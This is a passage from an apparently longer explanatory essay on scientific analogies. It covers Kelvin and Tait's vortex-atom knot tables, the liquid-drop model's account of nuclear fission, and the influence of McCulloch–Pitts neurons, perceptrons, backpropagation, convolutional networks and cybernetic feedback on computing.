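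Mathematicians later credited Tait with the stronger conjecture that such twists alone can turn any alternating drawing without loose loops into any other such drawing of the same knot. Epple notes that Tait never stated it and may not have believed it. If it is true, Little's count is reliable for alternating knots, though not for others.

Proofs came only after the New Zealand mathematician Vaughan Jones discovered a new invariant in 1984. The Jones polynomial is an algebraic expression that one can calculate from any drawing of a knot and that comes out the same for every drawing. For one form of the trefoil it is

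t + t³ − t⁴

The powers run from 1 to 4, a span of 3. For any drawing of a knot, the span is at most the number of crossings, and for an alternating drawing without loose loops, it equals that number. Since the span is the same for all drawings of the same knot, none can have fewer crossings than the alternating one. Kunio Murasugi was among those who proved Tait's first conjecture this way in 1987. William Menasco and Morwen Thistlethwaite proved the conjecture about twists in 1993, also with the help of Jones's polynomial.

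### How much credit does the analogy deserve?

Tait wrote that Kelvin's theory had led him to study knots, so the vortex atom deserves credit for the tables, but the study of knots had begun earlier. The German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss had already devised a similar lettering, though nobody published it until 1900, and his student Johann Listing discussed knots in an 1847 book on topology, the study of properties that survive continuous deformation. According to MacTutor's *Topology and Scottish mathematical physics*, the Scottish physicists learned of Listing's work only much later. Maxwell told Tait about it in January 1877, after Tait had begun studying knots, and Tait took from it the idea of using twists to compare drawings.

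The methods had little to do with vortices. Tait adapted one of his notations from the diagrams that chemists used for molecules, and Kirkman worked from polyhedra. The second and third of Tait's main papers on knots do not mention vortex atoms.

Topology had other sources too, including Bernhard Riemann's work on complex functions and Henri Poincaré's on the motion of three bodies under gravity. The tools that confirmed Tait's tables in the 1920s came largely from Poincaré's work, and Jones found his polynomial while studying algebras of operators. Without Kelvin, mathematicians would probably still have studied knots, but later and without Tait's tables or conjectures to start from. Epple also argues that physicists like Kelvin and Tait gave topology some of its early legitimacy, because it seemed to be about matter.

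Tait's knot tables survived because they did not depend on atoms being vortices. Tait needed only closed loops that cannot pass through themselves, and vortex rings in a perfect fluid are such loops. Kelvin's circulation theorem also survived, because it is about fluids. The lasting result here concerned the source of the analogy, whereas for Carnot and Bohr it concerned the target, the engine or the atom.

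### Knotted fields since Kelvin

Physicists have since made or predicted several kinds of knots and rings in fluids and fields, but none supports Kelvin's claim that the chemical elements are knots in a fluid. In 2013 Dustin Kleckner and William Irvine of the University of Chicago made knotted vortices by suddenly accelerating specially shaped wings through water. The knots soon came undone, as vortex lines broke and rejoined where they met. This does not contradict Helmholtz's theorems, which apply to fluids without friction. Liquid helium at very low temperatures flows without friction and contains vortex rings whose circulation comes only in fixed amounts, but helium is itself made of atoms, so these rings cannot be the vortices that Kelvin proposed as atoms.

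The British physicist Tony Skyrme came closest to Kelvin's idea around 1960. According to Kragh, he acknowledged the vortex atom as an inspiration. He treated protons and neutrons as twists in a field. The twists last because the whole number that counts them cannot change gradually. His model has no fluid, and the elements do not correspond to different knots. In 1997 Ludwig Faddeev and Antti Niemi found that the equations of another field have stable knotted solutions, and they cited Kelvin and Tait. Falconer reports a suggestion by the fluid dynamicist Keith Moffatt that Kelvin would have done better with magnetic lines than with vortex lines. With magnetic lines, Kelvin might have found stable knots himself.

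In 2025 the physicists Minoru Eto, Yu Hamada and Muneto Nitta showed that knots could have formed soon after the big bang if certain proposed additions to particle physics are correct. These knots would have decayed long ago, perhaps leaving the slight excess of matter over antimatter from which ordinary atoms formed.

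## What did picturing the nucleus as a liquid drop explain about fission?

An atomic nucleus resembles a drop of liquid in several ways. In 1939 physicists used the resemblance to explain fission, in which a heavy nucleus splits into two large pieces. The analogy is false because the protons and neutrons in a nucleus do not jostle each other as molecules in a liquid do. Physicists still use the liquid-drop picture in fission calculations, with corrections for what it leaves out.

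### Why a nucleus resembles a drop

Water has the same density in a drop as in a bath, and nuclei have nearly the same density whatever their size. The volume of a nucleus is therefore proportional to its number of nucleons, A, and its radius to the cube root of A. The force between nucleons, like the force between water molecules, reaches only near neighbours. Boiling off a gram of water takes the same heat however much water there is, and similarly, pulling most nuclei apart into separate nucleons takes about 8 MeV per nucleon. (An MeV is a million electronvolts, and a chemical reaction releases only a few electronvolts per atom.) Nucleons at the surface have fewer neighbours, which gives the nucleus a surface tension that pulls it towards a spherical shape.

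Stuewer (2013), in *An Act of Creation*, traces two lines of work on this picture. One dealt with the masses of nuclei. A nucleus weighs slightly less than its separate nucleons, and the missing mass gives its binding energy, the energy needed to separate them. Gamow had imagined a drop of alpha particles. After the discovery of the neutron in 1932, Heisenberg recalculated the energies for protons and neutrons, and in 1935 his student Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker published what physicists now call the semi-empirical mass formula. In its usual modern form, the binding energy in MeV of a nucleus with Z protons is

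B = 15.55A − 16.96A^(2/3) − 0.704Z²/A^(1/3) − 23.03(A − 2Z)²/A ± 12/√A

- The volume term, 15.55A, is the attraction each nucleon would feel if it had neighbours on all sides.
- The surface term, 16.96A^(2/3), subtracts what the nucleons at the edge lack.
- The electrical term, 0.704Z²/A^(1/3), is the repulsion between protons, which acts across the whole nucleus.
- The asymmetry term, 23.03(A − 2Z)²/A, is the cost of having unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. Two identical nucleons cannot occupy the same quantum state, so surplus neutrons have to take higher energy levels.
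- The pairing term, 12/√A, allows for the tendency of like nucleons to form pairs. It is positive if the numbers of protons and neutrons are both even, negative if both are odd, and zero if A is odd.

Mohammed-Azizi and Mouloudj (2021), in *Least-squares fitting applied to nuclear mass formulas*, fitted the first four coefficients of the liquid-drop mass formula to 2,452 measured nuclei. The typical error was 3.06 MeV, compared with a binding energy of well over 1,000 MeV for a heavy nucleus. Only the first three terms describe a charged drop. The asymmetry and pairing terms come from quantum mechanics and have no counterpart in a drop of water.

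The other line of work dealt with nuclear reactions. In 1934 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues found that slow neutrons cause many reactions more readily than fast ones, which was hard to explain if a neutron passes through a nucleus almost freely. In 1936 Bohr proposed that the neutron quickly shares its energy with all the nucleons, forming a hot "compound nucleus" that lasts a relatively long time and then loses a particle, much as a warm drop loses a molecule by evaporation. He expected more energetic collisions to drive out several particles and very violent ones to make the whole nucleus explode, but he did not consider that it might split in two.

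### Barium from uranium

Physicists who fired neutrons at uranium in the 1930s expected to produce elements near it in the periodic table, since nuclei were known to emit only particles with one or two charges. In 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavle Savić found a product that behaved chemically like lanthanum, which has 35 fewer protons than uranium. It was lanthanum, but such a large change was "unthinkable at the time", according to Physics Today, and they thought it might be actinium. That December the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, which has 56 protons to uranium's 92, and their tests left little room for doubt.

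Hahn wrote to the Austrian physicist Lise Meitner, who had worked with him until she fled Nazi Germany that summer. She discussed his letter with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, when they met in Sweden for Christmas. A uranium nucleus could hardly turn into barium by emitting dozens of charged particles, because each would have to get past a strong electrical barrier. Meitner sketched a large circle with a smaller one inside it. Frisch took this to be the end-on view of a drop with a narrow waist, about to divide.

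Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, explained that electric charge weakens a drop's surface tension, and estimated that for nuclei the tension would vanish at around 100 protons. Uranium is close to this limit, so the small disturbance of absorbing a neutron could make it split. They also estimated the energy in two ways. Meitner knew the masses of the nuclei well enough to work out that two medium-sized nuclei would weigh less than one of uranium by the equivalent of about 200 MeV. Frisch calculated the energy with which two touching fragments would repel each other. With the nuclear radius that Bohr used later that year, the centres of two halves of uranium, with 46 protons each, are 14.5 femtometres apart (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ m), and the energy is

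1.44 × 46² / 14.5 = 210 MeV

The agreement was closer than the reasoning justified. Nuclei are about a fifth smaller than physicists then thought, which would raise Frisch's figure to about 260 MeV. But the fragments are stretched when they part, so their centres are farther apart, and they fly off with about 170 MeV. Both estimates were still accurate enough to show that the fragments would be easy to detect, and Frisch detected them on 13 January 1939. According to the Nuclear Museum, he named the process fission after a biologist told him that was the term for the division of bacteria.

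The drop model was probably necessary for this explanation, but not sufficient. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that uranium might break into several large pieces, but she offered no mechanism and few people paid attention. Bohr had the drop model and still missed fission. When Frisch told him the explanation, he exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Stuewer argues that Bohr was interested in nuclear reactions and never took in the work on nuclear masses, which treated surface tension and electrical repulsion as opposing effects. Meitner knew that work from Berlin, and Frisch knew Bohr's from Copenhagen.

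### Where the energy comes from

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron it becomes uranium-236. The mass formula gives the energy released if this nucleus splits into equal halves, each with 46 protons and 72 neutrons:

| Term | Uranium-236, MeV | Two halves, MeV |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 3,669 | 3,669 |
| Surface | −648 | −816 |
| Electrical | −964 | −607 |
| Asymmetry | −264 | −264 |
| Pairing | 1 | 2 |
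| Binding energy | 1,794 | 1,984 |

Two equal drops have 26 per cent more surface than one drop of the same total volume, which adds 168 MeV of surface energy. Separating the protons into two groups lowers the electrical energy by 37 per cent, or 357 MeV. The split therefore releases about 190 MeV, though other fits of the coefficients give a few MeV less. The halves have too many neutrons to be stable, so they release more energy later by radioactive decay.

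### The barrier

If splitting releases so much energy, it is not obvious why uranium exists at all. Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler worked on this problem at Princeton in 1939. Wheeler (1967), in *Mechanism of fission*, recalled that they first had to ask why a drop should resist division, since an ideal fluid can be divided as finely as one likes. They pictured a landscape in which each point is a possible shape of the drop and the point's height is the energy of that shape. All routes from a sphere to two fragments cross a ridge, and the height of the lowest pass is the energy a nucleus needs to split.

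Suppose the sphere stretches so that its tips move outwards by a small fraction s of the radius. Its surface energy rises by 2s²/5 of its original value, and its electrical energy falls by s²/5. A round nucleus therefore resists stretching only if its electrical energy is less than twice its surface energy. With the coefficients above, this means

Z²/A < 2 × 16.96/0.704 = 48.2

For uranium-238, Z²/A is 35.6. The figures available in 1939 put the limit only 17 per cent higher than that, but Bohr and Wheeler (1939), in *The Mechanism of Nuclear Fission*, did not trust them. They worked backwards from experiments, which suggested that uranium-239 needs about 6 MeV to split, and got a limit of 47.8. They could then calculate the barrier for other nuclei and compare it with the energy that a nucleus gains by absorbing a neutron:

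| Target | Nucleus formed | Barrier, MeV | Energy gained, MeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | Uranium-236 | 5¼ | 6.4 |
| Uranium-238 | Uranium-239 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Thorium-232 | Thorium-233 | 7 | 5.2 |

When uranium-235 absorbs even a very slow neutron, the resulting uranium-236 has more than enough energy to split. Uranium-239, formed when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, is about ¾ MeV short, so the neutron has to supply the rest as kinetic energy. The liquid-drop calculation took uranium-239's fission barrier, the energy needed to split it, as an input. It then predicted a barrier of about 7 MeV for thorium, and experiments with fast neutrons gave about the same value.

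The liquid-drop model explains less than half of the difference in how easily uranium-235 and uranium-238 fission. When uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-236 with about 1.2 MeV more than it needs to fission. Uranium-238 becomes uranium-239, which is about 0.8 MeV short. The difference in barrier height accounts for ¾ MeV of this 2 MeV gap. The rest comes mainly from pairing, because uranium-235 has an odd number of neutrons and the added neutron completes a pair, whereas uranium-238 has an even number.

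Bohr had not needed the drop to work out, on a walk across the Princeton campus, that slow neutrons split uranium-235. Uranium strongly absorbs neutrons of about 25 electronvolts without splitting. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, so if it were absorbing them, each nucleus would have to catch more neutrons than quantum mechanics allows. Uranium-238 must therefore absorb them, and if it does not split at that energy, it will not split at a lower one, which leaves uranium-235 as the isotope that slow neutrons split. This argument relied on Bohr's compound nucleus, but not on surface tension.

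The theory also led to the correct prediction that slow neutrons would split plutonium-239, which nobody had yet made. Wheeler credited this application especially to the physicist Louis Turner, and recalled that the wartime plutonium project began with only this theoretical estimate to support it.

### What the drop gets wrong

Bohr had assumed that a nucleon travels only a short distance before it hits another, as a molecule in a liquid does. But most collisions in an undisturbed nucleus cannot happen, because the quantum states the nucleons would scatter into are already full. Nucleons therefore move almost independently. Wheeler later called it "the great accident of nuclear physics" that the distance a nucleon travels between collisions is neither very short nor very long compared with the nucleus. As a result, the independent-particle and liquid pictures can both work in part.

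In 1949 Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen independently developed the shell model, in which each nucleon moves in the average field of all the others. Its energy levels form groups, or shells, like those of electrons in an atom. Nuclei are especially stable when they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50 or 82 protons or neutrons, or 126 neutrons, because these numbers exactly fill the shells. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons. The liquid-drop mass formula gives it a binding energy of 1,626 MeV, but the measured value is 1,636 MeV, a difference more than three times the formula's typical error.

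The drop model also wrongly predicts that a heavy nucleus will split into equal halves. When slow neutrons split uranium-235, the heavier fragment usually has about 140 nucleons and the lighter one about 96. Meitner and Frisch had said that the sizes would depend on "finer structural features" and perhaps on chance. Bohr and Wheeler expected fragment sizes to vary, with larger differences as the nucleus received more energy. In fact, equal splits become more common at higher energies, because heating a nucleus weakens the effect of its shells.

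Bohr and Wheeler also tried to extend the analogy to the neutrons released in fission. When a stretched drop breaks, tiny droplets often form where the neck was, and they suggested that some neutrons might appear in the same way. They also considered that neutrons might evaporate from the hot fragments afterwards, which is how most of them turned out to be released.

### Keeping the drop as one term

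In the late 1960s the Soviet physicist Vilen Strutinsky found a way to combine the drop with the shells. The energy of a nucleus of a given shape is

E = E(drop) + δE(shell) + δE(pairing)

The shell correction is the total energy of the levels that the nucleons occupy, minus what that total would be if the levels were spread smoothly. A wide gap above the last occupied level makes the correction negative and the nucleus more stable. The correction depends on shape, because stretching a nucleus shifts its levels.

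The liquid-drop model accounts for nearly 99 per cent of the binding energy of a heavy nucleus, according to *Theory of Nuclear Fission* (Schunck and Regnier, 2022). But 1 per cent of uranium's binding energy is 18 MeV, three times the height of the fission barrier, so a small correction can change the result completely. A correction for the nucleus's shell structure explained why nuclei near uranium all need about the same energy to split, which the drop model alone does not predict. It also explained fission isomers, nuclei that stay for a while in a stretched shape before they split. They sit in a dip between two humps in the barrier, whereas the drop model predicts only one hump.

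Okada, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Classification of fission modes in 236U using a six-dimensional Langevin approach*, simulated how uranium-236 splits. They described the shape of the nucleus with six numbers and treated a change of shape as motion across an energy landscape, with friction and random jolts from the nucleons. They started a million simulated nuclei from the normal shape and followed them until half a million had split. Most split unequally, in two main ways, with average fragments of 99 and 137 nucleons or 96 and 140. This roughly matched experiments, though the calculation gave slightly too many equal splits. The heavy fragments had gaps in their energy levels at or near the numbers of protons or neutrons that fill shells. Even the rarer equal split, which physicists usually explain with the liquid-drop model alone, showed a gap at 46 protons.

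Shells can also produce the equal split that the drop predicts. *Dynamical selection of fragment shell effects in spontaneous fission* (2026) reports calculations in which fermium-264 divides mostly into two nuclei of tin-132, which has full shells of 50 protons and 82 neutrons. The same calculations suggest that shells alone do not determine how a nucleus splits. Thorium-232 may begin to form tin-132 well before it breaks, but this need not determine which fragments are most common, because the motion up to the break also matters.

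Other physicists now calculate fission without treating the nucleus as a drop. They use density functional theory, which calculates the energy of the nucleus from the distribution of its protons and neutrons and an effective force between them. Surface tension and shells both emerge from this one calculation. Schunck and Regnier report that such methods have become competitive with the older ones as computers have improved. The methods are still incomplete, and *Microscopic Theory of Nuclear Fission* (2022) calls the understanding of fission "fragmentary" after more than eighty years. The nuclear data libraries that engineers use often still rely on simplified models and concepts from the 1950s and 1960s.

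## What did comparing brains, organisms and machines produce?

Two papers published in 1943 compared living things to machines. In one, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the brain as a logic circuit. In the other, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow explained purpose by the kind of feedback that steers a torpedo. According to Piccinini (2004), McCulloch saw the two projects as parts of one solution to the mind–body problem, in which feedback would explain purposes and logic would explain ideas. Neither project solved that problem, but computer scientists, engineers and biologists still use results that grew out of them.

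### A nerve net that feels heat

A nerve cell either sends a full electrical pulse or sends none. McCulloch thought this made a pulse like a proposition, which is either true or false, and he wanted to describe the brain in symbolic logic. In order to do so, McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, made five assumptions:

1. A neuron fires completely or not at all.
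2. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses (connections from other neurons that encourage it to fire) are active at almost the same moment, whatever the neuron did before.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at a synapse.
4. Activity at any inhibitory synapse stops the neuron from firing.
5. The connections do not change with time.

Piccinini calls the assumption about delays crucial because it synchronizes all the neurons. McCulloch and Pitts could then describe each step of the net's activity as a logical function of earlier steps. The biophysicist Nicolas Rashevsky and his group, to which Pitts belonged, had already modelled networks of neurons, but they used continuous mathematics to describe how often neurons fired.

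McCulloch and Pitts showed how the method works with an illusion. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, a person may feel heat, but if it stays longer, the person feels only cold. Their circuit has a heat receptor, a cold receptor, a neuron for each sensation, and two neurons in between, here called a and b. They obey these rules:

- Neuron a fires one step after the cold receptor.
- Neuron b fires if, one step earlier, a fired and the cold receptor did not.
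- The heat-sensation neuron fires one step after b or the heat receptor.
- The cold-sensation neuron fires if a and the cold receptor both fired one step earlier.

The table shows which neurons fire when a cold object touches the skin for one step or for three.

| Step | Brief touch | Longer touch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cold receptor | Cold receptor |
| 1 | a | Cold receptor, a |
| 2 | b | Cold receptor, a, cold sensation |
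| 3 | Heat sensation | a, cold sensation |
| 4 | None | b |
| 5 | None | Heat sensation |

In McCulloch and Pitts's circuit, the brief touch produces a sensation of heat and the longer one a sensation of cold, as they intended. But the circuit also produces a flash of heat after the longer touch ends, which is not part of the illusion they described. They offered the circuit only as a possible mechanism and pointed out that different nets could produce the same illusion.

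### What McCulloch and Pitts proved

McCulloch and Pitts proved that a logical formula can describe the behaviour of any net of neurons without loops. They also proved the converse, that one can build a net to match any formula of the right kind. The formula has to be false when every input is silent, because in their theory no neuron fires without input.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that some of their assumptions were false. Inhibition may only make a neuron harder to fire, rather than stop it from firing, and learning changes the connections, which they had treated as fixed. They proved that for any net with these features, some fixed net can do the same things, apart from differences in timing. For example, a loop of neurons that keeps firing once triggered can replace a synapse that becomes effective through use. They did not think the brain learns in this way, and wrote that "neither of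 us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

McCulloch and Pitts also compared their nets with Turing machines, Alan Turing's idealised computers, which read and write symbols on an endless tape. They wrote, without giving a proof, that a net could match a Turing machine if it had a tape and the means to read and write on it, and that without a tape it could compute only some of the same numbers. Piccinini corrects the common belief that they proved their nets can compute anything a Turing machine can.

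In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951), the American logician Stephen Kleene worked out what the nets can do on their own. He found the 1943 treatment of nets with loops "obscure" and started again. A net recognises a pattern of past input when one particular neuron fires if and only if the pattern has occurred. Kleene showed that nets can recognise exactly the patterns that can be built from simple ones using "or", "followed by" and "repeated any number of times". For example, a net can recognise that it has received an odd number of pulses, but it cannot always tell whether two inputs have sent equal numbers, because n neurons have only 2ⁿ possible states and the count may grow beyond any limit.

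Kleene showed that the same holds for any finite automaton, a device with a finite number of states. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, listed the 1943 nerve nets among the first definitions of such devices. Programmers still search text with regular expressions, a notation descended from Kleene's.

Computer design also drew on the nets. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann used idealised neurons to describe the circuits of EDVAC, an early computer designed to hold its program in memory. His draft's only citation is to McCulloch and Pitts, according to Communications of the ACM. Engineers now call such elements logic gates. The American engineer Claude Shannon had provided another route to them in 1938, when he showed how to design switching circuits with the algebra of true and false, without mentioning neurons. By using neurons, von Neumann could probably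 describe a computer's logic without deciding what to build it from.

### How wrong was the neuron?

Neurons fire all-or-none pulses, but what they communicate depends on much more than whether a pulse occurs. Physiologists had known since Edgar Adrian's work in the 1920s that a sensory nerve signals a stronger stimulus by firing more often. Kleene thought it unlikely that any available model fitted the nervous system exactly. He gave breathing as an example of partly continuous control, since it depends on the level of carbon dioxide in the blood. Later research found that a neuron's branches can process signals themselves, and that chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond.

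These errors did not affect the theorems, which are about idealised nets and hold whatever real neurons are like. But when McCulloch and Pitts applied the theorems to people, they concluded that the fundamental relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic, because every mental event consists of all-or-none pulses. This does not follow even if the pulses are all-or-none, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack, as when black and white dots make a picture with shades of grey.

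Neurophysiologists largely ignored the theory. Piccinini suggests this may be because it made no predictions they could test, and notes that McCulloch and Pitts did not use it directly in their own later experiments. The theory's lasting results were in computing, much as those of the vortex atom theory were in mathematics.

### A neuron that learns

McCulloch and Pitts nets do only what their designers wire them to do. In 1958 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network that learns from examples. In its simplest form it has one unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The unit fires if

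w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the connections, called weights, and θ is the threshold. If the unit gives the right answer, nothing changes. If it stays silent when it should fire, each active input's weight goes up by 1 and the threshold goes down by 1. If it fires when it should be silent, the changes go the other way.

Suppose the unit has to learn "or", which means firing when at least one input is on. It goes through the four possible inputs again and again, and makes four mistakes:

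| Mistake | New w₁ | New w₂ | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent with only x₂ on | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Fired with both off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Silent with only x₁ on | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fired with both off | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If some choice of weights and threshold gives the right answer for every example, the rule reaches such a choice after a finite number of corrections, and every answer after that is right.

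Often there is no such choice. Suppose the unit should fire when exactly one input is on. It has to stay silent when both are off, so θ is at least 0. It has to fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than θ. But then their sum is also greater than θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. In 1969 the American computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book with many results about such limits. Three McCulloch–Pitts neurons in two layers can do this task, but Rosenblatt's rule could not train the earlier layer.

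### Why backpropagation did not come from biology

Most modern networks learn by backpropagation, which solves this problem with calculus. Take a chain of two units, in which the earlier one turns an input x into h = f(ux), and the later one turns h into an output y = f(vh). Here u and v are weights, and f is the function that turns a unit's total input into its output. If the right answer is t, a convenient measure of the error is E = ½(y − t)². The chain rule gives the effect on E of a small change in the earlier weight:

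∂E/∂u = (y − t) × f′(vh) × v × f′(ux) × x

The training program then changes u slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In a large network, the calculation starts at the output and works backwards, reusing each layer's results for the layer before it, so the program can adjust millions of weights with little more computation than it takes to run the network.

This method does not work with all-or-none neurons. Their output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so f′ is zero there and the formula gives no correction. Engineers had to use units with graded outputs, giving up the feature of neurons that had inspired McCulloch. The formula also contains v, so the correct change to one synapse depends on the strength of another synapse further along the chain. Nerve fibres normally carry pulses in one direction only, so it is hard to see how that information would get back.

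The mathematics of backpropagation came from outside biology. Control engineers used similar calculations around 1960 to find the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets. The American researcher Paul Werbos described the method in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Werbos later said that Sigmund Freud's idea of psychic energy flowing between nerve cells had helped inspire it. If so, backpropagation came partly from another false analogy, though not from anything biologists had observed.

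Scientists still disagree about whether the brain learns by something like backpropagation. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) traces the widespread belief that it cannot to a sceptical 1989 paper by Francis Crick, and argues that several longstanding proposals show how it could. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for signs of backpropagation in recordings of people's brains as they viewed natural images. The error signals in an artificial network did not match the brain's activity in the expected order or places. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks may form similar representations but probably learn them by different mechanisms. Engineers did not learn backpropagation from the brain, whether or not the brain uses it.

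### From a cat's visual cortex to image recognition

Studies of vision had a more specific influence. In 1959 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond only to light in one small region of the eye's field of view. They called these simple cells and later described complex cells, which respond to a similar pattern over a wider area. They suggested that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells.

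Fukushima (1980) built the neocognitron, a network with two kinds of layer. The first detected features in small patches of an image, and the second tolerated small shifts in their position. Repeating this pair several times allowed the network to recognise a shape wherever it appeared. The network learned without being told the right answers. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with a similar arrangement to read handwritten digits. Researchers call such networks convolutional.

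Convolutional neural networks assume that the units in a layer detect the same feature at different places, so the units all share one set of weights. Gershman (2024) points out in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that Hubel and Wiesel's own data contradicted this assumption. The simple cells they recorded in 1959 differed in shape, and the regions the cells responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. In 1974 they reported that these regions grow larger away from the centre of vision.

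The false assumption of shared weights was very useful. Suppose each unit in a layer takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in an image of 28 by 28. There are 24 × 24 = 576 such patches, so the layer would need 576 × 25 = 14,400 separate weights. With shared weights it needs only 25, so it learns from far fewer examples. The brain suggested this arrangement, but it works because a digit looks the same in the left half of an image as in the right, which has little to do with the brain.

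### How much does AI owe to the brain?

Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue that neuroscience is a rich source of new algorithms, and that the human brain is "the only existing proof" that human-level general intelligence is possible. This is a good reason to work on brain-like machines, even for someone who expects to get the details wrong. It may also explain why some researchers kept working on neural networks when other methods performed better.

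Gershman thinks AI researchers were only "loosely inspired" by the brain, and that more ideas have moved from engineering to neuroscience than the reverse. One of his examples is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of how animals learn to associate events in 1981, and a better one in 1990, using largely the same animal data. In between, Sutton worked out an algorithm called temporal-difference learning by analysing the general problem of learning to predict. Gershman argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. Later in the 1990s, researchers discovered that some dopamine neurons behave much as the algorithm predicts.

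This argument shows that the data were not enough, though they may have been necessary. Sutton and Barto wanted to explain animal learning as well as build machines, and without the first aim they might have studied a different problem. Gershman accepts that animal learning inspired the algorithm in a weak sense.

Lists of resemblances pose a similar difficulty, because a resemblance does not show where an idea came from. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) lists several features of current AI that have counterparts in the brain, including convolution, rewards and attention, the mechanism that lets a language model weigh the relevant parts of a text. But engineers introduced this form of attention in 2014 to help translation programs cope with long sentences. The paper also points out that large language models, unlike the brain, process text in separate chunks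 called tokens, use dense matrix multiplications rather than sparse signals, and do not change their weights during use. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) likewise credits neuroscience with principles behind deep learning, but notes that standard models struggle to add to their knowledge bit by bit.

The history of convolutional networks suggests that their success came mostly from data, hardware and optimisation, although the layered design that made use of them was modelled partly on the visual cortex. Their basic design changed little between 1989 and 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network in an annual competition to label photographs. They had improved the training method and trained the network on 1.2 million labelled images using two graphics cards. The right label was missing from its top five choices for about 15 per cent of the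 photographs, against 26 per cent for the runner-up.

Neuroscience may have more to offer on energy use. A brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb. Gershman once suggested that a new Harvard institute should limit its computing to that much power if it wanted to advance brain-inspired AI, but the institute did not take up the idea.

### Purpose as feedback

Wiener and Bigelow came to the idea of feedback through a wartime project to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and a goal.

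Many scientists distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to make a future event cause a present one. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) avoided this by defining a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because it does not move towards any final state. In negative feedback, the object's present distance from the goal acts as a signal that corrects its movement, so no future event has to act as a cause.

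They also distinguished behaviour that the goal guides throughout from behaviour that it guides only at the start. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly to correct the movement by sight. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which requires prediction as well as feedback.

The most striking part of the paper is about a tremor. People with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, may show no problem at rest. But if such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings back and forth more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that a machine with badly adjusted feedback does the same. Suppose that a hand starts 10 cm from its target and that each correction is a fixed multiple, g, of the distance it sees. The error after each correction is (1 − g) times the error before it:

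| Multiple, g | Start | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 cm | 5 cm | 2.5 cm | 1.25 cm |
| 1.5 | 10 cm | −5 cm | 2.5 cm | −1.25 cm |
| 2.5 | 10 cm | −15 cm | 22.5 cm | −33.75 cm |

A minus sign means that the hand has overshot. Late corrections have the same effect as large ones, because the hand has moved by the time they arrive. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in movement. Later research supports part of this. Signals from the eyes and limbs take a noticeable fraction of a second to affect a movement, and many neuroscientists now think the cerebellum predicts the result of a movement before those signals arrive. If they are right, the tremor would come from a failure of prediction, which leaves the patient relying on late feedback.

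Philosophers were less convinced by the definition of purpose. Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, called the 1943 paper "highly original and provocative" but disputed its account. One difficulty is that people pursue goals that do not exist. Someone may search an empty pocket for matches, but matches that are not there cannot send signals. A defender could reply that the person compares what the hand feels with a mental picture of matches. That reply places the goal inside the person, whereas the paper had deliberately considered only outward behaviour.

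"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" claimed only that the same analysis of behaviour applies to both animals and machines. It described the two as different inside, since organisms are mostly soft protein and machines mostly metal. It also noted that a television builds up its picture one point at a time, while the eye uses over 100 million receptors at once, and joked about what would have happened if engineers had copied animals and given locomotives legs.

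### A machine that rewires itself

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to explain how an animal could find new ways to keep itself alive. In 1948 he demonstrated the homeostat, a machine made of four connected units. Each unit had a pivoted magnet. The magnet's position determined the current that the unit sent to the others, and the currents the unit received turned the magnet. If a magnet strayed too far from the centre, a switch moved that unit to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random. The machine had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of settings, and it kept switching until it found one that held all the magnets near the centre. When someone reversed a connection, it searched again.

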